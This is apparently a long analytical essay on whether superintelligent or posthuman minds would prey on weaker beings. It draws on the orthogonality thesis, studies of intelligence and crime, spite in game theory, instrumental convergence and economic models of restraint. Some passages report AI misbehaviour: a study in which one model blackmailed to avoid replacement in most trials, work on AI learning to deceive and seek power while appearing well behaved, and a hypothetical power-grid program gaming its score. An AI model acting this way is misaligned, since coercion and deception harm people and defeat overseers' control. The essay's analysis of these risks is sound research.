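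Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis. Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a mind could believe that predation is wrong and remain unmoved, so the third premise of the convergence argument would be false. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. A mind could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, so knowing what is right still wouldn't ensure that it acted rightly. It could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs, so intelligence wouldn't ensure that it discovered moral truths. Or it could be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

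He treats moral facts in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully comprehends them is certain to act on them, a mind could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. This argument is compatible with the existence of moral truths, so someone who firmly believes in them can accept the orthogonality thesis.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "intelligence". If working out what is right is a cognitive task, a superintelligence in the usual broad sense will probably be better at it than any human. The second premise would then be close to true by definition, provided that there are moral truths to discover. Bostrom's narrower definition allows for a brilliant planner that is very bad at ethics. His definition is more useful here, because a potential victim must worry about any being that can plan well enough to overpower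 them, whether or not it counts as superintelligent in the broad sense.

People often miss that the thesis is only about which minds are possible, many of which nobody will ever build. It therefore removes the guarantee that intelligent minds will be moral, but it doesn't show that they probably won't be. Bostrom does address likelihood when he adds that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. Petersen's questions about paperclips cast some doubt on that, but pi is a harder case for him because a programmer can define its digits exactly, though perhaps not what counts as having calculated one.

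Petersen also replies that a mind's goals may depend on its beliefs about the world. A person who wants above all to please the gods, and then stops believing in them, has to want something else. A superintelligence might change its beliefs this deeply many times, and its goals could hardly stay the same. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are wholly independent, but it doesn't show that the new goals would be kinder. A person who loses faith in the gods might stop burning heretics for their sake, but might also stop feeding the poor.

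### Why knowing might not lead to acting

Moral realists believe some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, but they disagree about how such truths motivate people. Some hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it. Others think the judgement and the motivation are separate, and that most people who judge theft to be wrong avoid it because they also happen to care about doing right.

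On the second view, a superintelligence could know moral truths without being moved to follow them, as a crooked accountant knows tax law. This knowledge might even make it a better predator by helping it find and exploit people who feel bound by their promises.

The first view doesn't support the convergence argument much better, because some motivation may not be enough. Plenty of people believe they ought to give more money to charity and feel slightly motivated to do it, but spend the money on themselves instead. The argument requires the moral motive to always outweigh competing motives, however strong they are.

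Socrates' reply to this sort of case was that nobody knowingly does wrong. Perhaps the boat owner doesn't fully understand what the money would have meant to a starving child, and would have given it away if the child's hunger had been as vivid to him as his own. This is fairly plausible about humans, since picturing someone's pain vividly tends to hurt. But that hurt seems to come from human sympathy rather than from understanding, since a skilled torturer also needs to know exactly what hurts. The defender could insist that nobody fully understands a wrong unless it moves them. That would make the third premise true by definition, but we would then have much less reason to accept the second, that every intelligent mind would achieve this kind of understanding.

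### Intelligence and violent crime

Humans vary in intelligence, so researchers can check whether the more intelligent ones prey on others less. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), the largest study described here, linked Swedish registers on 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The men had taken an intelligence test for military service at about 18, with scores from 1 to 9. The study compared these scores with the men's convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Violent crime included robbery, assault, kidnapping and unlawful threats but not sexual offences.

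Conviction rates fell at every step up the scale. In a subsample of brothers, men with no violent conviction scored 5.2 on average, and men with at least one scored 3.8.

A bad home might cause both low scores and violence. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town barely changed the link between them, but comparing brothers weakened it. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for each extra point on the test was −0.19 across families but only −0.10 between full brothers. If a man has a 6% risk of a violent conviction, a score two points higher would correspond to a risk of about 2.7% using the first coefficient and 4% using the second. Errors in the test explain some of this drop, because they distort comparisons between brothers more, but Frisell and colleagues calculated that they were very unlikely to explain all of it. They concluded that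 something brothers share growing up accounts for part of the link.

Even the part that remains may not be an effect of intelligence. Impulsiveness probably runs in families about as strongly as intelligence does, so comparing brothers doesn't remove its influence. If impulsive men tend to do worse on tests and get into more fights, impulsiveness could produce the same pattern.

### Offending less or getting caught less

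The Swedish data also cover only convicted offenders. Frisell and colleagues think part of the link probably arises because less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse in interrogations and trials.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether low IQ is linked to delinquency only because intelligent offenders escape notice. They compared three groups of 13-year-olds in New Zealand: delinquents known to the police, delinquents with no police record, and children with no history of delinquency. If the explanation were right, the delinquents without records should have scored about as well as the law-abiding children. Instead, both delinquent groups scored lower than those children and did not differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence that the link isn't purely a matter of detection, at least among children, but it is a poor guide to adult fraud,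 where planning matters more.

The criminologist James Oleson found a different pattern among very intelligent adults. For *Criminal Genius* (2016), he gave a 72-offence questionnaire to 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and 756 controls with an average of 115.4. To his surprise, the high-IQ group was more likely to report having offended, and reported more offences. Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, looked at eight violent crimes in the same sample. The high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests but fewer convictions. Marvelli's (2017) review of Oleson's book, also titled *Criminal Genius*, instead reports fewer arrests for the high-IQ group, perhaps because the book covers all 72 offences. In both accounts, intelligent offenders seem better at avoiding punishment.

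This sample has serious problems. Oleson recruited the high-IQ group from elite universities, prisons and a society for people with exceptional IQ scores, but recruited no controls from prisons. He had to estimate some of the IQs from education, occupation and similar information. Many of the offences, such as drug use and copying copyrighted material, are crimes but not clearly predation, and even the eight "violent" crimes include attempted suicide.

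The controls were also well above average, so the study compares very clever people with fairly clever ones. Marvelli reports Oleson's suggestion that offending may be highest at both ends of the intelligence range. The Swedish test could hardly detect a rise in offending among the most intelligent, because the highest score on a nine-point scale of that kind covers roughly the top 4% of people. Oleson's sample is too unrepresentative to establish such a rise, but his results are a reason not to assume that the Swedish trend continues indefinitely as intelligence increases.

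Oleson's interviews, some of which appear in *High-IQ Crime*, suggest how intelligence might fail to prevent crime. One man had a successful career in management consultancy before he lost his job and, at 43, robbed his first bank after doing what he called a feasibility study. The police caught him at his third bank, which he had intended to be his last. A member of the high-IQ society said that very intelligent people easily see the hypocrisy of lawmakers and often feel that existence is meaningless, and that it is a short step from there to thinking laws are meaningless too. These are only anecdotes, but the second describes how clever people can also reason their way out of their scruples, a possibility the convergence argument leaves out.

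### Better morals or better foresight

If intelligence reduces predation among humans, it could do so by making people care more about others, or by making them better at seeing when predation will leave them worse off. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) provides some evidence on which explanation is right, from experiments with 792 university students.

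The main experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. The researchers had tested everyone's intelligence and put high and low scorers into separate sessions without telling them why.

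Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring sessions but stayed at about 40% in the others.

A player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 2 points immediately, but loses 23 points in every later round if the partner defects from then on. When the game has a 75% chance of continuing after each round, an average of three rounds follow, so the expected loss is 69 points. When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance to 50%, the expected loss fell to 23 points, and cooperation was low among both the more and the less intelligent players, apart from one unusual session. If the more intelligent players had cooperated out of general kindness, a shorter game shouldn't have made so much difference. They were also no more likely than the others to say that they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice.

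The researchers think the less intelligent players more often lost sight of their long-term strategy when they could make a small immediate gain. This fits the results of another game, the stag hunt, in which nobody can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, even in the short run. Both groups soon learned to cooperate in that game and kept doing so.

However, some evidence points to motives other than foresight. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Stephen Burks and others of a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can then send some back. More intelligent players sent more money. As responders, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. The game was played only once, so they could not gain from this in later rounds. This looks like a sense of fairness, or at least a habit of reciprocity that persisted when it no longer benefited them.

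The distinction matters because foresight makes a being peaceful only when predation would hurt its own interests. A far-sighted being that expects neither retaliation nor lost trade has no selfish reason to hold back. The experiments didn't test this case, because every player had the same two moves and the same power to punish.

### Minds without human feelings

All these people, including the bank robber, have human brains. Bostrom argues that we overestimate how much people differ because we compare them only with other people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but he thinks they would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

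Most humans have some capacity for sympathy, guilt and shame, which evolved in a social species. Studies that compare more and less intelligent humans therefore show mainly how intelligence affects minds that already have these feelings. It might help such a mind notice whom it is hurting, or resist a temptation it would later regret. The same increase in intelligence might make a mind without these feelings behave worse. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which, among people with psychopathic personalities, higher intelligence may go with more violence. They cite these studies only in passing, and the effect may not be real, but it is what one would expect if the benefits of intelligence depended on feelings that psychopaths lack.

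How far the human evidence applies therefore depends on where a mind comes from. Bostrom thinks an intelligent alien from a social species might well have in-group loyalty or resent free-riders, since it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not have either trait.

Chu (2014), in *How can we Prevent Transhumans' Violent Behavior Toward Humans?*, agrees that advanced beings would have no reason to copy our social instincts, but still expects them to be peaceful. He argues that competition is fiercest between species with identical needs, so minds with very different motives won't compete. This confuses motives with needs. A mind that counts sand and a mind that writes poetry want different things, but both need energy and could benefit from having more of it. Chu himself notes that our species wiped out its close relatives as it spread across the world.

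Posthumans are the beings most likely to inherit human feelings. According to Bostrom, an uploaded person might keep some of their original motives even after being enhanced to superintelligence, though he warns that uploading or enhancing them could easily corrupt those motives. The studies of human crime and cooperation are some guide to how such a person would behave, as long as they can still feel sorry for someone they have hurt.

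## Malice, spite and indifference as motives for harm

A being that never feels pity still needs a reason to hurt someone. Three possible reasons are malice, spite and indifference. A malicious being values another's suffering for its own sake. A spiteful being will accept a loss to leave another worse off. An indifferent being does harm in the course of getting something else it wants.

Indifferent, spiteful and malicious beings would stop causing harm under different conditions. Suppose a being is boiling its neighbours' ocean. If it is indifferent and merely needs somewhere to dump waste heat, it will accept an equally good place elsewhere. If it is spiteful and resents its neighbours for having the better planet, it will refuse the alternative, because it wants them to lose what they have, even if the loss doesn't hurt them. If it is malicious, it wants them to suffer, so it may lose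 interest if they have already left.

Real cases will often involve more than one of these motives, and authors distinguish between them differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Most malice would count as spite under that definition, because almost everyone prefers not to suffer.

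Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* says that an AI has a motivation for a result if it tends to choose actions that it believes will lead to that result. The model is meant to predict what the AI will do, without describing what goes on inside it. A program could therefore be spiteful in this sense without feeling resentment.

### How malice could be carried forward

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider what people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao could do with much better technology. They define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for power or wealth, and narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance. Psychopathy combines callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt, and sadism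 is pleasure in other people's pain.

Of these traits, only sadism is malice as defined here. A psychopath who robs you may be indifferent to whether it hurts. The traits are still worth studying together because people who have one tend to have the others. They also vary in degree. Plenty of people enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but few would enjoy watching him being tortured.

The historical argument has weaknesses, several of which Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Political instability or extreme ideologies might explain the great atrocities better than any leader's personality. Historians may also look harder for signs of sadism in leaders who did great harm, and so find more of them. But the argument about posthumans depends on only two claims, that some humans are sadists and that some sadists gain power, and both are hard to dispute.

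Copying is the most direct way for such traits to reach the future. The characters of a few people will matter a great deal if the first uploaded minds multiply to fill a digital economy. If a trillion minds descended in equal numbers from 100 uploaded people, and one of those people was a sadist whose copies kept the trait, ten billion of the minds would be sadists. Althaus and Baumann therefore favor screening candidates for uploading, especially the earliest. That would require a test that a clever, charming sadist couldn't fake, and nobody has one yet. They add that competition among the copies could produce malevolence even if none of the originals had it.

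Genetic enhancement could make people more intelligent without making them kinder. Genetic differences account for roughly 30% to 50% of the variation in adult personality, by estimates Althaus and Baumann cite, so parents who selected embryos for intelligence alone could have brilliant children who are no less likely to be cruel. Althaus and Baumann suggest rejecting embryos whose genetic scores for dark traits are above, for example, the 99th percentile, which would barely change the average person. But a government could call independence of mind an "antisocial tendency" and select against that instead, an objection they also raise. They don't argue for enhancement as such, but claim that if people do enhance their children, extremely intelligent sadists would pose risks greater than any plausible benefit.

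The case for malice in artificial minds is weaker. Some proposals for training an AI rely on a person's judgements to shape its values, and that person might be malevolent. A design based closely on the human brain could also reproduce its faults. Althaus and Baumann also suggest that training might reward behaviour resembling malevolence, as evolution seems to have done in some humans. But a program that learns to win by exploiting others would not necessarily value their pain when it had nothing to gain.

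In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries even more about fanatics than about sadists, specifically fanatics who believe that wrongdoers deserve extreme suffering and who count almost everyone outside their own creed as a wrongdoer. *What is malevolence* also warns that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions. Making a mind care more about right and wrong could therefore make it crueller if its morality includes retribution. Intelligence might reduce a fanatic's malice more than a sadist's, because the fanatic's hatred depends on beliefs that could turn out to be false.

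### How competition can favour spite

Spite harms whoever has it, so natural selection or training might remove it, depending on how they select winners.

Selecting programs by relative performance can reward spite. Suppose a developer trains ten programs, each of which would score 100, and keeps only the best. One program gives up a point of its own score to lower each of the others' scores by five. It finishes on 99, the others finish on 95, and the developer keeps it. If the developer had kept every program that scored above 90, the sabotage would have gained it nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore recommends selecting programs on absolute rather than relative performance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same pressure and adds the case of several agents all instructed to control one limited resource.

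Spite can also pay because of how others respond to it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, analyse a simple game that shows how. Two players each choose a level of activity, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the first player's payoff is

*a*₁(*κa*₂ + *m* − *a*₁).

The second player's payoff has the same form. The number *κ* measures how one player's activity affects the other, and it is negative when they get in each other's way. Each player acts so as to maximise its own payoff plus *α* times the other's. A selfish player has *α* = 0, an altruist has a positive *α*, and a spiteful player has a negative one. Selection works only on the payoffs themselves. In earlier work on this game, Alex Possajennikov found that it settles at

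*α* = *κ* ÷ (2 − *κ*).

Suppose, for example, that two fishing fleets share a lake, with *m* = 60 and *κ* = −1, so each fish is worth 60 minus the total catch. The formula gives *α* = −1/3, which means a fleet with the favoured motive will give up one unit of profit whenever this costs its rival more than three units. The catches and profits are as follows.

| The two fleets | Catches | Profits |
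|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| One spiteful, one selfish | 24 and 18 | 432 and 324 |
| Both spiteful | 22.5 and 22.5 | 337.5 and 337.5 |

A spiteful fleet earns more than a selfish one against either kind of rival. Against a selfish rival it earns 432 instead of 400, and against a spiteful rival it earns 337.5 instead of 324. So spite spreads, and once all fleets are spiteful, each earns less than when all were selfish. Both fleets would have earned 450 if each had caught only 15.

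The spiteful fleet gains because its rival knows that it will overfish, and the rival's best response is to catch less. Spite therefore helps a player in this game only when others can see it, so minds able to read each other's motives may not be peaceful. The same mechanism can also favour kindness. If *κ* is positive, so that each player's activity helps the other, selection favours a positive *α*.

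DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the result is fragile. A fleet could commit to catching 30, whatever anyone else does. A selfish rival would then earn most by catching 15, and the committed fleet would earn 450 without any ill will. A population of spiteful fleets is also vulnerable to newcomers with what game theorists call a secret handshake. The newcomers behave like everyone else towards outsiders, but recognise one another and catch only 15 each when they meet. They do as well as the spiteful fleets against outsiders and better among themselves, so they take over.

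Both tricks work if strategies can be arbitrarily complicated. When DiGiovanni and colleagues penalized complexity, the strategy with the lowest penalty in a single game was to choose the ordinary selfish catch every time. Across many different games, however, one general motive can incur a smaller penalty than a separate rule for each game. In their numerical experiments, a large enough penalty on separate rules brought altruism and spite back. A superintelligence could probably use much more complicated strategies than an animal can, which is a reason to think it would have less need of spite as a shortcut. The reason is weak, because its motives would depend on the penalty that applied while they were forming.

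Revenge is a more familiar form of spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that few humans wish to harm everyone, but nearly all want to punish wrongdoers, and hostility to outsiders is common. Revenge probably began as a deterrent, but people often take it even when it deters nobody. An AI could learn the habit by imitating them.

An AI could also learn excessive revenge by itself. Suppose training produces a group of agents that cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its excessive harshness. The flaw would appear only after someone made a mistake in the real world.

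Spite also makes a being more willing to fight. If each side would lose 30 units in a war, a selfish being counts the war as a loss of 30, but a being with *α* = −1/3 counts it as a loss of 20, because the enemy's losses are worth 10 to it. For this reason the Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make AIs less spiteful even if developers fail to give them good goals in other respects. It isn't confident that this is possible. It also concedes that an AI known to be free of spite might get worse deals, although it expects this effect to be small.

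### Hawks, doves and backups

The Hawk-Dove game gives a rough idea of how many aggressors a population can support. It comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* cites their 1973 paper, *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, as an early source for the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the game, individuals meet in random pairs to contest a prize worth *V*. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it or give way.

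- If two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*, so the average payoff is (*V* − *C*) ÷ 2 each.
- If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes *V* and the dove gets nothing.
- If two doves meet, they get *V* ÷ 2 each.

Let *p* be the share of hawks. A hawk's average payoff is *p*(*V* − *C*) ÷ 2 + (1 − *p*)*V*, and a dove's is (1 − *p*)*V* ÷ 2. When hawks are rare they do better than doves, because they nearly always meet someone who gives way. As they become common they meet each other more often and get hurt. If *C* is greater than *V*, the two payoffs are equal when

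*p* = *V* ÷ *C*.

Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses a prize of 2 and an injury penalty of 10, which gives a stable population with 20% hawks. If the members kept backups of themselves, losing a fight would be much less serious. Lowering the penalty to 4 to reflect this raises the stable share of hawks to 50%.

In this model, partial protection against injury also raises the total damage. Two hawks meet in a fraction *p*² of encounters, and each of these fights does *C* damage to the loser, so the average damage per encounter is *p*²*C*, or *V*² ÷ *C*. This is 0.4 when *C* is 10 and 1 when *C* is 4, because fights become less than half as harmful but more than six times as common. If *C* falls below *V*, everyone becomes a hawk and further reductions in *C* lower the damage, but *C* would have to fall below 0.4 before the population was better off than it had been without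 backups.

Abundance has the opposite effect because it lowers *V*. With *C* at 4, cutting the prize from 2 to 0.8 brings the share of hawks back down to 20%, and the damage falls to 0.16. Whether posthuman life would have more hawks than ours therefore depends on whether the value of prizes falls faster than the severity of injuries. The value of ordinary goods might, but there is no reason to expect the value of rank or command over others to fall at all.

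The model describes populations in which successful strategies spread because their users leave more descendants or attract more imitators. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* explains that the players needn't be rational or know anything about one another, as long as their strategies pass to the next generation. The model could fairly describe digital minds that copy themselves whenever they have the resources to, but it is a poor description of minds that plan, since they could find out whom they were dealing with, remember who cheated them, or agree to share the prize. The game also assumes that the players are equally strong, so it doesn't apply when a superintelligence meets a human.

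### Indifference and the usefulness of resources

Malice and spite require a being to care about its victims in some way. Most possible goals have nothing to do with us, but a being pursuing one of them could still be dangerous.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are likely to help a being whatever it ultimately wants, so many intelligent beings will probably pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and a being can pursue an intermediate goal without one, as most people do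 when they file their tax returns.

Resources matter most for predation, because with mature technology matter and energy could serve almost any purpose. Even a modest goal may not protect us. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check the count and confirm that each paperclip meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the machine has no other use for the resources. A being that cared only about its home planet could likewise use the rest of the galaxy to defend it.

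Expansion could also take few resources. Bostrom describes spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. A civilisation would have to build only one such craft itself, and after that even small benefits would justify spreading further. He adds in a footnote that humans might be a threat to a being that expands this way and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". A being that used humans as resources would be preying on them without ill will.

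Indifference also makes good behaviour unreliable. A being that wants more digits of pi will help its neighbours as long as helping produces more digits, but Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if it expected destroying them to produce more. Years of friendly behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do after becoming much stronger.

The thesis is easy to overstate. More resources can be useful to a being without being worth every sacrifice, and the 32-paperclip machine keeps checking only while it gives up nothing it cares about by doing so. Bostrom says that a being with no easy way to acquire resources may not bother, and that one that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may have nowhere to expand. He also admits that other powerful beings complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands, which is a large gap for this report because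 it is about beings that live among others.

The thesis also does not show that anyone will build minds with such goals, and the orthogonality thesis shows only that such minds are possible. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that current training methods could produce them. They think AI systems could learn to deceive because it earns higher reward, form goals that conflict with human interests, and pursue those goals by seeking power while appearing well behaved. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, lists several ways to resist the wider argument that power-seeking AI will bring catastrophe. One is to deny that anyone able to build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity would have a strong incentive to build them.

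### Crimes by machines

Some legal scholars now treat harmful conduct by AI as a subject for criminology. Tacconelli's preliminary conference draft, *The Rise of Machine Criminology*, proposes a field that would study why machines behave harmfully and leave aside whether the law should hold them liable. It distinguishes "virtual crimes", which would be crimes if a human committed them, from "synthetic crimes", which have no human counterpart.

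In one imagined synthetic crime, a program that balances a city's electricity supply discovers that it scores higher when demand fluctuates, so it causes fluctuations and then corrects them. It puts the whole city at risk out of indifference, without wanting to harm anyone. Firefighters have occasionally done something similar by starting fires in order to put them out. But a firefighter who does this knows that he is endangering people and has to overcome or lack the usual scruples, while the program may represent nothing except demand and its score.

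Experiments can test whether AI systems will do harm when their goals seem to require it. *TrustMI* (2026), a study on controlling how much AI assistants trust their users, includes a blackmail scenario from a test called Agentic Misalignment. In one version, the model has an explicit goal and faces replacement, and the researchers measured how often it resorted to blackmail. The model has an instrumental reason to do so, because it can't pursue its goal if it is replaced.

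Alibaba's model Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of trials when the researchers did not alter its level of trust. The other five models, which included a smaller version of Qwen 3.5 and Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B, never did, so neither model family nor size explains the difference. The percentages and margins of error are consistent with 25 trials per model, and a model that took no harmful actions in 25 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 13%.

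Qwen 3.5 27B's blackmail rate also depended heavily on the researchers' adjustments. At five settings, from −2 to +2, the rates were 8%, 52%, 76%, 92% and 48%. Adjusting something other than the model's goal was therefore enough to make blackmail rare or very common. This fits badly with the idea that any sufficiently capable agent will calculate that blackmail serves its goal and act accordingly. If that were the whole explanation, the other models must have held back because they didn't see the opportunity, and the rates don't show this.

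Like the simulated agents that killed for energy, the model may be continuing the story its prompt suggests rather than defending its goal, and we can't tell which from the rate of blackmail alone. The rate is also not an estimate of how often such models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where a reason for blackmail may rarely arise and there are usually harmless ways to pursue a goal. The scenario does establish that at least one recent model will often coerce people when its situation gives it a reason to, without any instruction to be malicious.

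### Living beside beings that want more

The essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* disputes that conflicting goals lead to catastrophe. Using examples from nature, it argues that agents seeking power for different ends usually end up benefiting each other, avoiding conflict because of what they would lose by fighting, or ignoring each other. It argues that there is no reason to expect anything different between humans and advanced AI.

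Two beings that are indifferent to each other don't have to fight just because both could use the same atoms. Fighting uses up resources, so a being that wants as many as possible should prefer an unclaimed asteroid to a defended one. Indifferent beings are in this respect easier to live with than malicious or spiteful ones, because they don't mind their neighbours doing well.

However, the examples are less reassuring than they look. Species that live side by side today are the survivors, so counting them leaves out those that a stronger neighbour wiped out. The argument also concerns agents that are powerful enough to affect one another. People who drain a marsh to build houses don't dislike the frogs, but they have no need to negotiate with them because the frogs can't stop them.

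## When a stronger mind gains more by taking than by trading

The frogs also have little that the people draining their marsh want. A weaker being that makes something useful is in a better position, because even a stronger mind that cares nothing for it may buy what it makes if buying brings more than seizing.

### Becker's rule and Hume's powerless creatures

The economics paper *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) explains crime without assuming that criminals have unusual motives. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, an offence is worthwhile when its extra gain over the alternative exceeds the probability of punishment times the severity of the punishment. If a theft would bring in 100 and honest work 20, the extra gain is 80, so a one-in-ten chance of punishment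 will deter the thief only if the punishment is as bad as losing more than 800.

If the expected punishment is its probability times its severity, an authority that rarely catches thieves can compensate by punishing them more harshly. Becker suggests that English-speaking countries did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because harsh sentences were cheaper than more police and judges. But harsh sentences don't deter an offender that nobody can punish. Its expected punishment is zero, so any gain over honest trade makes the offence worthwhile.

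In his discussion of justice, Hume imagines creatures that live among us and can reason, but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently. But we would owe them no justice, and they would have no property, since they would hold their possessions only as long as we allowed it. For Hume, the rules of property exist because they are useful to those who follow them, and the strong would gain nothing by following them with creatures that can't resist.

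Many people will reject this as an account of what we owe the weak, since a baby can't hit back either, but it is still a good account of the incentives. Hume's examples suggest that gentleness is a poor substitute for justice. He says that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His other human example is women. He says that men have enough force to keep women in slavery if they stand together, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance. He credits this to women's charm, which is doubtful, but the weak do generally fare better when the strong are divided.

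### Sanctions and rivals

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence might not take all it could from humans, even if it gave their welfare no weight. In his example, it wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He starts with a superintelligence that humans can punish and then weakens their position step by step.

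In the first version, a government can recover the stolen zinc and punish the thief, for example by cutting off its electricity, but it will do so only if the theft would cost people more than the punishment would. Suppose punishing the superintelligence costs 30. The government would punish it for stealing zinc worth 100, so the superintelligence, expecting this, trades instead. If it steals only 20 worth, the government will let it go. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

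A patient thief could therefore take 20 again and again. Thompson's first model contains only one theft, so this problem doesn't arise. In a longer game, people would have a reason to punish the first small theft, even at a loss, to discourage later ones.

Next, Thompson supposes that the superintelligence is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas. If it steals everything, people will permanently move some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. A far-sighted superintelligence will therefore skim, taking little enough that people stay, because it prefers a moderate amount every year to a large amount once and little afterwards. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which the superintelligences compete for victims by robbing them less.

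This protection works only if people can leave. A mind that can take whatever it likes from them could presumably also stop them from leaving, as East Germany did by building a wall. The rivals might also agree not to accept each other's refugees. People who do get away are still robbed by their new ruler, though less severely.

### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

In Thompson's third version, people have nowhere to go, because one superintelligence is far stronger than all the others or because the superintelligences collude. He argues that people would still be likely to avoid the worst. His argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares roving bandits with stationary ones. When many roving bandits compete to rob a population, nobody has a reason to invest or produce much, which leaves little for anyone, including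 the bandits. If one bandit settles down and monopolises the theft, he can collect it regularly as taxes. He then has a stake in the future output of his domain, which Olson calls an encompassing interest. This gives him a reason to keep order and provide other public goods, since a richer population yields more tax.

Thompson's condition for this kind of restraint uses four quantities:

- *S* is what the superintelligence gains in the first year if it takes everything.
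- *T* is what it gains every year if it takes only a moderate tax.
- *s* is what it gains in each later year after taking everything.
- *d* is its patience, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value to it now of one unit a year from now.

A tax that starts now and continues forever is worth *T* ÷ (1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* + *ds* ÷ (1 − *d*). If we multiply both by 1 − *d* and rearrange, taxing is at least as good when

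*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the superintelligence gives up this year by not taking everything. The left-hand side is the later income it would lose by taking everything, discounted for its impatience.

Suppose the stronger mind could seize 100 units now or take 40 every year. If it seized everything, its victims would produce so little afterwards that it could take only 10 a year from them. Taxing is then at least as good as seizing everything when 90*d* ≥ 60, so its patience, *d*, must be at least about 0.67. If *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 units and seizing everything is worth 190, but if *d* is 0.5, the values are 80 and 110.

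Something like this restraint can arise without any economic reasoning. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulated simple learning agents that gathered fruit and greens and could exchange them. In one run, an agent let two others trade after it received an offering of greens, much as in a protection racket. When the researchers controlled the agents to test this, the first agent got in the way of the exchange like a defender in basketball. This was only one run, and the agents were far from superintelligent, but it shows that restrained taking doesn't require much intelligence.

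### How patient would it be?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. This is doubtful for two reasons.

A long-lived ruler may still expect to lose power soon. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects to rule only briefly does best to confiscate any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. A superintelligence might expect to live for a million years but to lose its territory to a rival within three. Suppose its patience would otherwise be 0.99, but each year it has a 40% chance of losing the territory and all income from it. Next year's income is then worth only about 0.59 as much as this year's, which is below the 0.67 needed for restraint.

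The superintelligence may also have a very good use for resources now. If it can turn one unit of machinery into two within a year, then a unit a year from now is worth only half as much to it as a unit today, however long it expects to live. In the example, restraint is no longer its best choice once it can grow its resources by more than 50% a year. A mind that had just worked out how to build self-copying factories might well manage that. Limited energy would eventually slow this growth and make the mind more patient, but by then it might already have taken everything within reach.

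### Payment in advance

In Thompson's final version, the superintelligence has no long-term stake. It has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many others have claims on the same zinc. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

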